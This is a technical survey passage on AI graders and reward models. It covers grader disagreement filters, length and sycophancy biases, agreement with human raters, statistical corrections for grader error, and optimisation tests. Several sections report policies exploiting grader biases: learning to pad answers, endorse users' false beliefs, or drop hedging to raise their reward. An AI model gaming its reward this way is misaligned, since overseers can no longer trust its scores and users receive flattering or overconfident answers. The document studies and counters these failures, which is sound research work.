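Before AI graders were common, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement between reward models was a sign of error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, they trained several reward models from the same language model, with different data samples and different starting values in the last layer. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, and using it to choose which answers people should label next worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all started from the same language model.

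Results from Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) support this suspicion. Panels whose members were trained differently from the start generalised better than panels whose members differed only in later preference training, although their members still shared the errors described earlier.

In a different paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (October 2026) used disagreement among graders during training. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, with AI graders scoring its answers against rubrics. Their method first calculates each grader's expected rating from the probabilities the grader assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. It gives more weight to graders that are more certain.

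The method then drops answers on which the graders disagree too much. For two graders with ratings $r_1$ and $r_2$, it measures:

$$d = \frac{|r_1 - r_2|}{4}$$

On the medical questions, it drops an answer if $d$ is above 0.30, which means a gap of more than 1.2 points. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the same prompt, and less likely if it is below. A dropped answer gets the average reward of the remaining ones, so it doesn't push the policy in either direction.

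| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both graders, weighted by certainty | 0.330 |
| Both graders, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, but the full method still came first when a model from another family regraded them. The size of the gain is less certain. In a validation test, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 cut the score from 0.365 to 0.235, a far larger change than the gain over the best single grader. The reported HealthBench intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. On the science questions, the researchers repeated the training five times, and the improvement over the best single grader was not statistically significant.

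### What dropping disputed answers may lose

The filter works best when disagreements between graders are mostly noise, but here they arose because one grader was stricter than the other. The filter dropped about a quarter of the 25,600 training answers from four runs with two graders, and GPT-4o-mini, the more lenient grader, had given the higher rating to 99.61% of the dropped answers.

One dropped answer was to an ethics question about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow. The rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override the refusal, but it said that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek had applied the rubric correctly, but the filter removed the penalty that its low rating would have contributed. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could also discard cases in which one grader correctly identifies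 a safety problem.

In the tutor study, a filter that dropped the 530 disputed answers would have removed 520 sycophantic ones. The policy would have learned nothing from those failures, while the roughly 400 sycophantic answers that both graders missed would still have received good scores.

The filter also can't remove a length bias that both graders share. When training used only one grader, the average length of the policy's answers more than doubled, from about 1,600 characters to about 4,300 with DeepSeek and 3,900 with GPT-4o-mini, though some of the extra text may have been useful.

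### A triage procedure

These results support using disagreement to decide what people read first, combined with a random check of the agreements. For a test of sycophancy or length bias, the procedure is:

1. **Write down what counts as a failure.** Try the definition on a few hedged, polite and padded answers before grading the full set. If people can't agree on these examples, revise the definition.

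2. **Choose graders with different measured biases.** Use counterfactual pairs to measure them. Include a grader from outside the policy's own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), graders from four families favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

3. **Remove avoidable disagreement.** If the graders compare pairs, present each pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed. If the graders give scores, correct for one grader being stricter overall, but keep the original scores so that the correction doesn't hide real failures.

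4. **Sort the answers into three groups.** Separate those that all graders pass, those that all graders flag and those they dispute. Keep the size of each group, because the final estimate depends on it.

5. **Have people read the disputes.** Hide the graders' verdicts from the reviewers. If there are too many disputes to read, take a random sample. Record whether each dispute came from a grader's mistake, an unclear definition or a question with no clear answer.

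6. **Check random samples of the agreements.** Sample both the agreed passes and the agreed flags, and mix them with the disputes so that reviewers don't know which group an answer came from. If a random sample of $n$ agreed passes contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. In the tutor study, even a perfect result on 98 answers would have left room for about 120 hidden failures, and getting the limit down to 1% would have taken about 300 answers.

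7. **Estimate the total number of failures.** Multiply the failure rate in each sample by the size of its group, then add the groups together. Report the interval as well as the estimate, since a few hidden failures in a small sample can represent hundreds in the full set.

8. **Look for patterns in the failures that the graders missed together.** If the missed answers are unusually long or often side with the user, build counterfactual pairs to test that explanation. Then change the instructions or the graders and draw a new sample of agreements.

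9. **Use the human labels in training where possible.** A disputed answer that people have judged to be sycophantic is a useful negative example. If the developer drops disputed answers anyway, people should read a random sample of them to find out which failures the policy is no longer learning from.

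## Comparing graders with human raters

A panel of graders can share a bias that isn't visible in its scores, so a developer eventually needs labels from people. The most direct way to compare them is to give people and graders the same counterfactual pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, sycophancy and three other features of writing.

### People and graders on the same pairs

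The other three features were structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used RATE's double rewriting to make two answers to each, one with the feature and one without. The questions for the sycophancy pairs express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The sycophantic answer validates that opinion and echoes the user's wording.

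Three people compared the two versions in each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference data, scored the same pairs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also compared them as AI graders.

The skew rate is the share of pairs on which a grader prefers the version with the added feature. The miscalibration rate is the share on which the grader's choice conflicts with the human majority:

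$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |g_i - h_i|$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the grader prefers the version with the feature in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human majority. The ideal skew rate is the human one, not zero, because people may have good reasons to like a feature. But matching the human rate is not enough. If a grader prefers the longer answer only in the first two of four pairs, and people prefer it only in the last two, both have a skew rate of 50% but they disagree on every pair.

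The reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so the models conflicted with the human majority on only 12.6% of those pairs.

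The AI graders preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs.

These conflict rates are easier to interpret alongside the rate expected by chance. If a grader with skew rate $s$ and people with skew rate $h$ chose independently, they would conflict on a share $s(1-h) + h(1-s)$ of pairs. For jargon, this is 48.5%, and the actual rate was above 50%, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which jargon-heavy answers people would like. For sycophancy, chance would give about 50%, and the actual rate of 40.6% is only a little better.

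Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with preference. The average correlation over the five features was −0.12 for people, who mildly disliked them, and +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to give higher scores to responses with more of them.

To find the source of this difference, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. A reward model that learned only from these choices would score structured answers 0.64 higher and answers with jargon 0.18 higher. That could explain the preference for structure, and perhaps why the reward models tolerate jargon that other readers dislike. The explanation is weaker for length, sycophancy and vagueness, because their correlations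 with human choices were about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on new pairs, made by adding a feature to the rejected answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results by feature are less even:

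| Feature | Change in skew rate (points) | Change in miscalibration rate (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Retraining clearly improved the results only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models already chose the sycophantic response less often than people did, and retraining widened that gap. Whether this made them worse depends on whether the human rate is the right target.

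### When people are a poor reference

The people in this experiment often disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured their agreement by giving a pair 1 point for a unanimous vote and two-thirds of a point for a two-to-one vote, leaving out ties and three-way splits. The average was 85.7% for vagueness, 80.7% for structure, 77.3% for jargon, 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75%. (The comparison is rough, because the raters could also call a tie.)

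On length and sycophancy, the human raters' majority vote on any one pair may be little better than random. Any grader would disagree with random votes about half the time, so the reward models' 40.6% disagreement rate on sycophancy is weak evidence that they are flawed.

The skew rates are more reliable because they average over 100 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The AI graders' preference for sycophantic answers is well outside that margin. But indifferent raters would also choose the sycophantic answer 50% of the time, so the human rate of 50% doesn't show that people liked half of the sycophantic answers. Because these questions have no correct answer, the result shows that AI graders favor validation of an opinion more than these raters did, but not that they would accept a false claim for the sake of validation.

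Human raters can have the same biases that a developer wants to remove from a grader. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers often believed persuasive falsehoods. Like Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, they were also judging flattery aimed at someone else. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their raters a flat $1 for a task of three to four minutes, so the raters' dislike of long answers could partly reflect their working conditions.

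When an answer can be checked, such as the boiling point of water, a reference answer is a better standard than a vote among human raters. For other questions, the developer has to decide whose preferences count and choose raters accordingly.

### Agreement among people as a yardstick

When human raters disagree with each other, no grader can agree with all of them. A fairer standard is how well the raters agree among themselves, and two recent studies of sycophancy report both this and how well the grader agrees with people.

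In *FIGS*, three annotators scored 50 conversations from 1 to 4 on sycophancy and on how well the model acknowledged the user's feelings. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients pressed AI doctors for unnecessary scans, antibiotics or opioids. Three AI graders voted on how each doctor had responded, and two physicians independently rated 95 of the conversations. The table gives kappa, which is weighted for *FIGS* so that large differences in score lower it more than small ones.

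| Study | Judgement | Between people | Between AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FIGS* | Sycophancy | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| *FIGS* | Acknowledging feelings | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Peng and colleagues | Doctor gave in | 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| Peng and colleagues | Doctor refused appropriately | 0.90 | 0.87 and 0.77 |

The *FIGS* grader seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other, but the two columns measure different things. The human figure compares one annotator with another, while the grader's figure compares it with the median of all three, which is less noisy. If we treat kappa as a correlation and the median as an average, a fourth annotator who agreed with each of the others at 0.60 would agree with the panel at about:

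$$0.60 \times \sqrt{\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.60}} \approx 0.70$$

By this standard, the grader is slightly better than another person at scoring sycophancy and about as good at scoring acknowledgement of feelings. On a separate test set that one annotator labelled, its kappa was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for feelings, which is again about human level.

The human baseline for agreement is not very high. Two annotators gave the same score only 53% to 55% of the time, although their scores were within one point of each other more than 90% of the time. *FIGS* counts any score of 2 or above as a failure, so a one-point difference can decide whether a conversation passes.

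Peng and colleagues' AI panel matched the physicians almost perfectly on whether the doctor gave in. It was more lenient about refusals, rating 55.8% of conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the two physicians. The physicians judged that the doctor had avoided the question in 5.3% and 10.5% of conversations, but the panel never did. One of its three graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 7.4% of conversations evasive, but the other two outvoted it every time. A developer who checked only whether the panel and physicians agreed on the doctor giving in would have missed this leniency towards evasive answers.

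The physicians agreed with each other far more than Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowdworkers did. In that earlier study, agreement was highest on vagueness, which the researchers rated themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. Expertise may explain some of this, but the tasks also differed. The physicians judged whether a doctor had agreed to order a scan, which is close to a matter of fact, while the crowdworkers judged which answer was better. The researchers also knew what the vague answers were designed to test. Isolating the effect of expertise would require experts and crowdworkers to judge the same answers by the same criterion.

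In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding whether to keep a grader. Experts would grade answers without seeing the AI scores, and the developer would keep the grader if its agreement with the experts were statistically indistinguishable from their agreement with each other. They have not yet carried out this step. With few labels, even a poor grader may be indistinguishable from an expert. It would be safer to set a maximum acceptable shortfall in agreement and require enough labels to rule out a larger one.

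A grader can agree closely with the true labels and still have a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a grader that agrees with the true labels on 85% of a policy's answers can overstate or understate its success rate by 15 points if all the errors go the same way. If the errors favour one policy and penalise another, the grader could reverse a true difference of almost 30 points.

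Good agreement can also make a false result look convincing. Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests on raw AI scores in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. For many measures of agreement between numeric scores, the risk of a false positive peaked when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent grader adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one group of answers becomes statistically significant.

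### Correcting a rate

If people label a sample of answers, a developer can estimate how often the grader errs and correct its totals. Let $\theta$ be the true share of sycophantic answers. Let $q_1$ be the grader's sensitivity, the share of sycophantic answers that it flags, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of other answers that it clears. As with the approval rate of a lenient grader, the share it flags overall combines correct verdicts and mistakes:

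$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI graders:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose a grader flags 30% of answers, catches 80% of the sycophantic ones and clears 90% of the rest. The corrected rate is:

$$\frac{0.30 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.20}{0.70} = 28.6\%$$

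We can check this with 1,000 answers, of which 286 are sycophantic. The grader catches 229 of those and wrongly flags 71 of the other 714, for a total of 300 flags. The correction is small because the 57 missed answers nearly cancel the 71 false alarms. If only 5% of answers were sycophantic, the same grader would flag 13.5% of all answers.

The denominator, $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any error in the numerator, so a weak grader gives a corrected rate with a very wide interval.

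The correction also assumes that the error rates from the labelled sample hold for the answers being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used an AI grader to find similar points made by different reviewers. On labelled pairs, the grader had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of points by two human reviewers, although the labelled sample contained no such pairs. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the rates carry over.

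### Separate error rates as a test for bias

A biased grader violates this assumption because its error rates depend on length or agreement. Comparing error rates across groups of answers therefore tests for bias.

Suppose two policies each give sycophantic answers 20% of the time, but one writes short answers and the other long ones. The grader passes 90% of acceptable answers at either length. It flags 80% of the sycophantic short answers but only 70% of the sycophantic long ones.

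| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Rate flagged by the grader | 24% | 22% |
| Corrected with average sensitivity (75%) | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| Corrected with separate sensitivities | 20% | 20% |

Correcting both policies' results with the average sensitivity increases the false difference between them from 2 points to about 3. Using separate error rates removes the difference, and the gap between the grader's sensitivities for the two policies, 80% and 70%, measures the bias.

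Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case with real models. AI graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. On biology questions, one grader, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In this case study, applying the grader's error rates for one model to both models could reverse the sign of the estimated difference in accuracy and give an interval that excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison.

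The same test works for agreement with the user. Suppose a grader decides whether answers are right, and people have checked them against reliable sources:

| Answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 95% | 30% |
| Disagrees with the user | 85% | 15% |

This grader is more lenient towards agreeing answers, whether they are right or wrong. Overall acceptance rates would not be enough to show this, because they can differ between agreeing and disagreeing answers even when a grader is unbiased. If 80% of agreeing answers and 20% of disagreeing ones are right, an unbiased grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in both groups would accept 76% of the agreeing answers and 34% of the disagreeing ones.

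Differences in difficulty can still make this comparison misleading, as they can with the accuracy gap. A grader may find a user's false belief harder to reject than a wrong answer that contradicts the user, because the false belief is more plausible. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem. Human raters will also hide the bias if they accept the same plausible falsehoods as the grader, as will any other reference that shares the grader's errors.

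The test needs many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities of 80% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sycophantic answers needed in each group is about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.8-0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

If 20% of answers are sycophantic, people would have to label about 1,450 short answers and 1,450 long ones. A 20-point gap, between 80% and 60%, would take only about 400 of each. People can find sycophantic answers faster among flagged answers, as long as they also sample the unflagged ones and weight the two groups as in the triage procedure.

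A developer with few labels can restrict the error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these limits into the estimate and includes a version for graders whose error rates vary between kinds of output.

### Combining a few human labels with many AI scores

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the grader's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the grader's average over a large set of answers and adds the average difference between human and AI labels (human minus AI) on a small random sample. Suppose a grader flags 30% of 5,000 answers. People flag 27% of another 200, and the grader flags 32% of the same 200. The estimate is 30% + (27% − 32%) = 25%.

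*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form, with $\lambda$ setting how much the AI labels count:

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{large}} + \big(\bar h_{\text{sample}} - \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

Here $\bar g$ and $\bar h$ are the average AI and human labels. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased, however biased the grader is. At $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels, which is best if the grader's labels are unrelated to them. But unbiased means only that the estimate matches, on average, what people would have said about all the answers. If the raters prefer polished or agreeable answers, the corrected estimate reflects that preference.

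The human-labeled sample must also come from the answers under study, so each policy needs its own labels. Fiedler's simulations suggest that prediction-powered inference is worth the extra labeling, because it remained accurate when error rates differed between models, unlike the shared Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two methods when their assumptions held, and prediction-powered inference was still more precise, especially with weak graders.

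The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation $\rho$ between human and AI labels. With a very large set of AI labels and the best choice of $\lambda$, each human label is worth:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. For the grader that flags 30% of answers in the first example, $\rho^2$ is 0.48 and $\tau$ is 1.9, so 200 human labels give the precision of about 380. Arawjo suggests that a grader is worth using for this purpose when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and is too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software refuses to report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels.

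Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. For example, if 90% of a policy's answers are right, a grader that approves all of them is also 90% accurate but provides no information. At best, a grader with that accuracy would catch every wrong answer and reject an equal number of right ones. In that case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the grader's labels give as precise an estimate as 180 human labels alone.

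The proof assumes yes-or-no labels, and a slightly weaker version covers continuous AI scores. The proof does not rule out larger savings when a grader is better at checking answers than the policy is at writing them, for example because the grader has a reference solution. However, the grader in the 30% example saves slightly less than half the labels, even though it labels 87% of answers correctly and only 71% of the policy's answers are free of sycophancy.

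In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, using a grader rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half, and did so only when one of the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. Without correction, a grader that marks answers by comparing them with its own can even rank models better than itself in reverse order. If several models get right everything that the grader does, the grader marks each further correct answer wrong for differing from its own, so the best model gets the lowest score.

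These methods usually assume that the developer chooses what people will label before seeing any results. For rankings, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets the developer use earlier votes to decide which pair of models people compare next. This helps when a few models are nearly tied and most of the human effort should go to comparing them. The intervals remain valid even if the assumed model of people's preferences is wrong.

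## Optimising against a grader to expose its biases

Human labels can test a grader only on answers that people have checked. Training against the grader produces different answers, because it favours whatever the grader scores highly, including answers that no tester thought to write. An optimisation test reproduces this on a small scale. The tester uses the grader to select answers or train a policy, then compares the results with the original policy's answers to the same prompts. The comparison needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the grader, such as an exact answer check, and measures of length, agreement with the user and any other feature the grader might reward.

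Suppose best-of-16 on questions like the one about boiling water raises the scores and makes the answers 40% longer. The share of answers that endorse a false belief rises from 5% to 10%, while the share of correct answers stays at 80%. The extra agreement is plainly harmful, but the extra length is harder to judge because the longer answers could be clearer or more complete.

### How much of the gain was length

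An early test of this kind came from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with user votes) and RLCD (conversations, with synthetic preferences). To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average score rose within each band:

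$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of all answers that fall in band $b$. Suppose half of a policy's answers are short and score 0, and half are long and score 1. After training, 10% are short and score 0.1, and 90% are long and score 1.1. The average score has risen from 0.5 to 1.0, but only by 0.1 within each band. So 20% of the gain remains when length is held fixed, and the other 80% comes from writing more long answers.

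| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after | Share of gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained at equal length, but few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original policy. This kept the average answer to 120 tokens, and still only 15.1% of the gain remained at equal length. The method counts any gain from moving to a longer band as an effect of length, even if the longer answers contain more useful information.

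The last column comes from policies trained without any learned reward model. Their reward depended only on how close the answer's length $\ell$ was to a target $L$:

$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

These policies beat the original policy about as often as the ordinarily trained ones did. AI graders judged the comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues caution that those graders may favour length themselves. But length bias in the graders can't fully explain these wins. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the original policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original policy ruled out repetitive padding and so encouraged more descriptive answers.

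They also tried to remove the bias by balancing the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the resulting policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those of the ordinarily trained policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the within-prompt correlation between length and score only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, although the data no longer favoured long answers overall.

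### When optimisation increases agreement

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derived the exact condition under which optimisation makes a behaviour more common. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the original policy's answers that endorse it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the endorsing answers and $m_0$ the average over the others, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ the strength of optimisation. In the ideal solution to the training problem, the share of endorsing answers changes by:

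$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. This makes precise the earlier rule that the outcome depends on average scores under weak optimisation but can depend on a few very high scores under strong optimisation.

Suppose half of the answers correct the user and score 1. The other half endorse the user's false belief, and 95% of these score 0.5 while 5% are unusually persuasive and score 3. The endorsing answers have a lower average score, 0.625. At $\beta = 1$ their share falls slightly, from 50% to 49%, but at $\beta = 2$ it rises to 75%.

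The effect of best-of-N can reverse in the same way as N grows. With four answers, there is usually no persuasive endorsement, so a correction usually wins and the share of endorsements falls to 15%. With 64 answers, there is likely to be at least one, and the share rises to 80%. A tester who stopped at best-of-4 would conclude that the grader reduces sycophancy. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that the same reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy in ordinary best-of-N but often favoured sycophantic replies when choosing from thousands.

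Converting human choices into scores is also sensitive to extremes. Suppose 90% of endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, yet a reward model that fits these choices perfectly gives them an average score 0.09 lower than the correction's. The share of comparisons that endorsing answers win is therefore not enough to predict the effect of weak optimisation.

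### How often reward models met the condition

Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged an earlier one. The researchers instructed language models to write 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the two sets' average scores.

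Siding with the user scored higher than correcting them on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the largest had no clear advantage. On most prompts the correction scored higher, so weak optimisation should reduce sycophancy there.

The researchers checked this prediction by running best-of-N on ordinary answers from a different policy. As $N$ increased, the share of sycophantic picks rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Researchers can therefore use scores for deliberately written answers to predict the direction of change before training a policy. The second policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, though this was a single pair of models.

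The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style, because the instructions for agreeing answers asked for support while those for corrections asked for accuracy, and the researchers did not match the answers for length or tone. The reward models were also small by current standards.

If a grader meets the condition, the theory gives the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from rising on that prompt. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every endorsing answer:

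$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

In the example, no penalty is needed at $\beta = 1$, and a penalty of 0.56 points is enough at $\beta = 2$. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with this correction. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement, and it must apply only when the user is wrong. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through omission.

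### A length penalty with side effects

Penalising one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a common correction for length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the earlier length experiments, and subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

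Four policies were trained for 600 steps at each of three penalties, and all of them were given the same tests. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the policy wrote its own answer and stated how likely it was to be right. The MMLU questions were multiple choice. In the sycophancy test, the user questioned the policy's answer.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
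|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

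Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The next row is the chance that the policy states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that its confidence carried no information about which answers were right.

The heavier penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became less accurate and more confident. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes. Sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it had little room to increase because the original policy already abandoned 65% of its right answers.

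The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to a loss of hedging. Hedging uses tokens, and Fein and colleagues had found that reward models penalise it, so a length penalty further favours removing it. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether confidence raised the policy's score.

Between no penalty and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher confidence for the other 4. Accuracy varied considerably across the four policies, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment covers only one original policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

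Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was little length bias to correct. The lighter penalty returned answers to about their original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were within the noise. The clear harm came from pushing answers well below their original length. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the lighter penalty's results as a smaller version of the same effect, which four training runs may be too few to detect.

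### Why a fixed audit set can miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can always distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

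The proof uses a simplified policy whose answers vary in three features, which we can call length, confidence and correctness. Only correctness matters for quality, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length from the sum. If each feature has a variance of 1, and confidence and correctness are uncorrelated in the policy's original answers, the correction changes the average correctness and confidence of the optimised policy by:

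$$\Delta_{\text{correctness}} = -\beta\,\rho_{\text{length, correctness}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\beta\,\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}$$

Each $\rho$ is a correlation among the original policy's answers. If its longer answers tend to be less correct, removing the reward for length improves correctness. If its shorter answers tend to be more confident, removing that reward makes it more confident. At $\beta = 1$, four policies with different correlations give four different results:

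| Length and confidence | Length and correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another bias grew |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | One bias replaced another |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the policy differs between rows. The audit set, reward model and correction are the same, so any accuracy, correlation or win rate calculated on the audit set is also the same.

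The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall in the middle two rows. The table reverses the sign, but the argument still holds because Lamparth and colleagues count a shift in either direction. Their definition is so broad that a correction that shortened answers and also reduced overconfidence would not count as a clean success.

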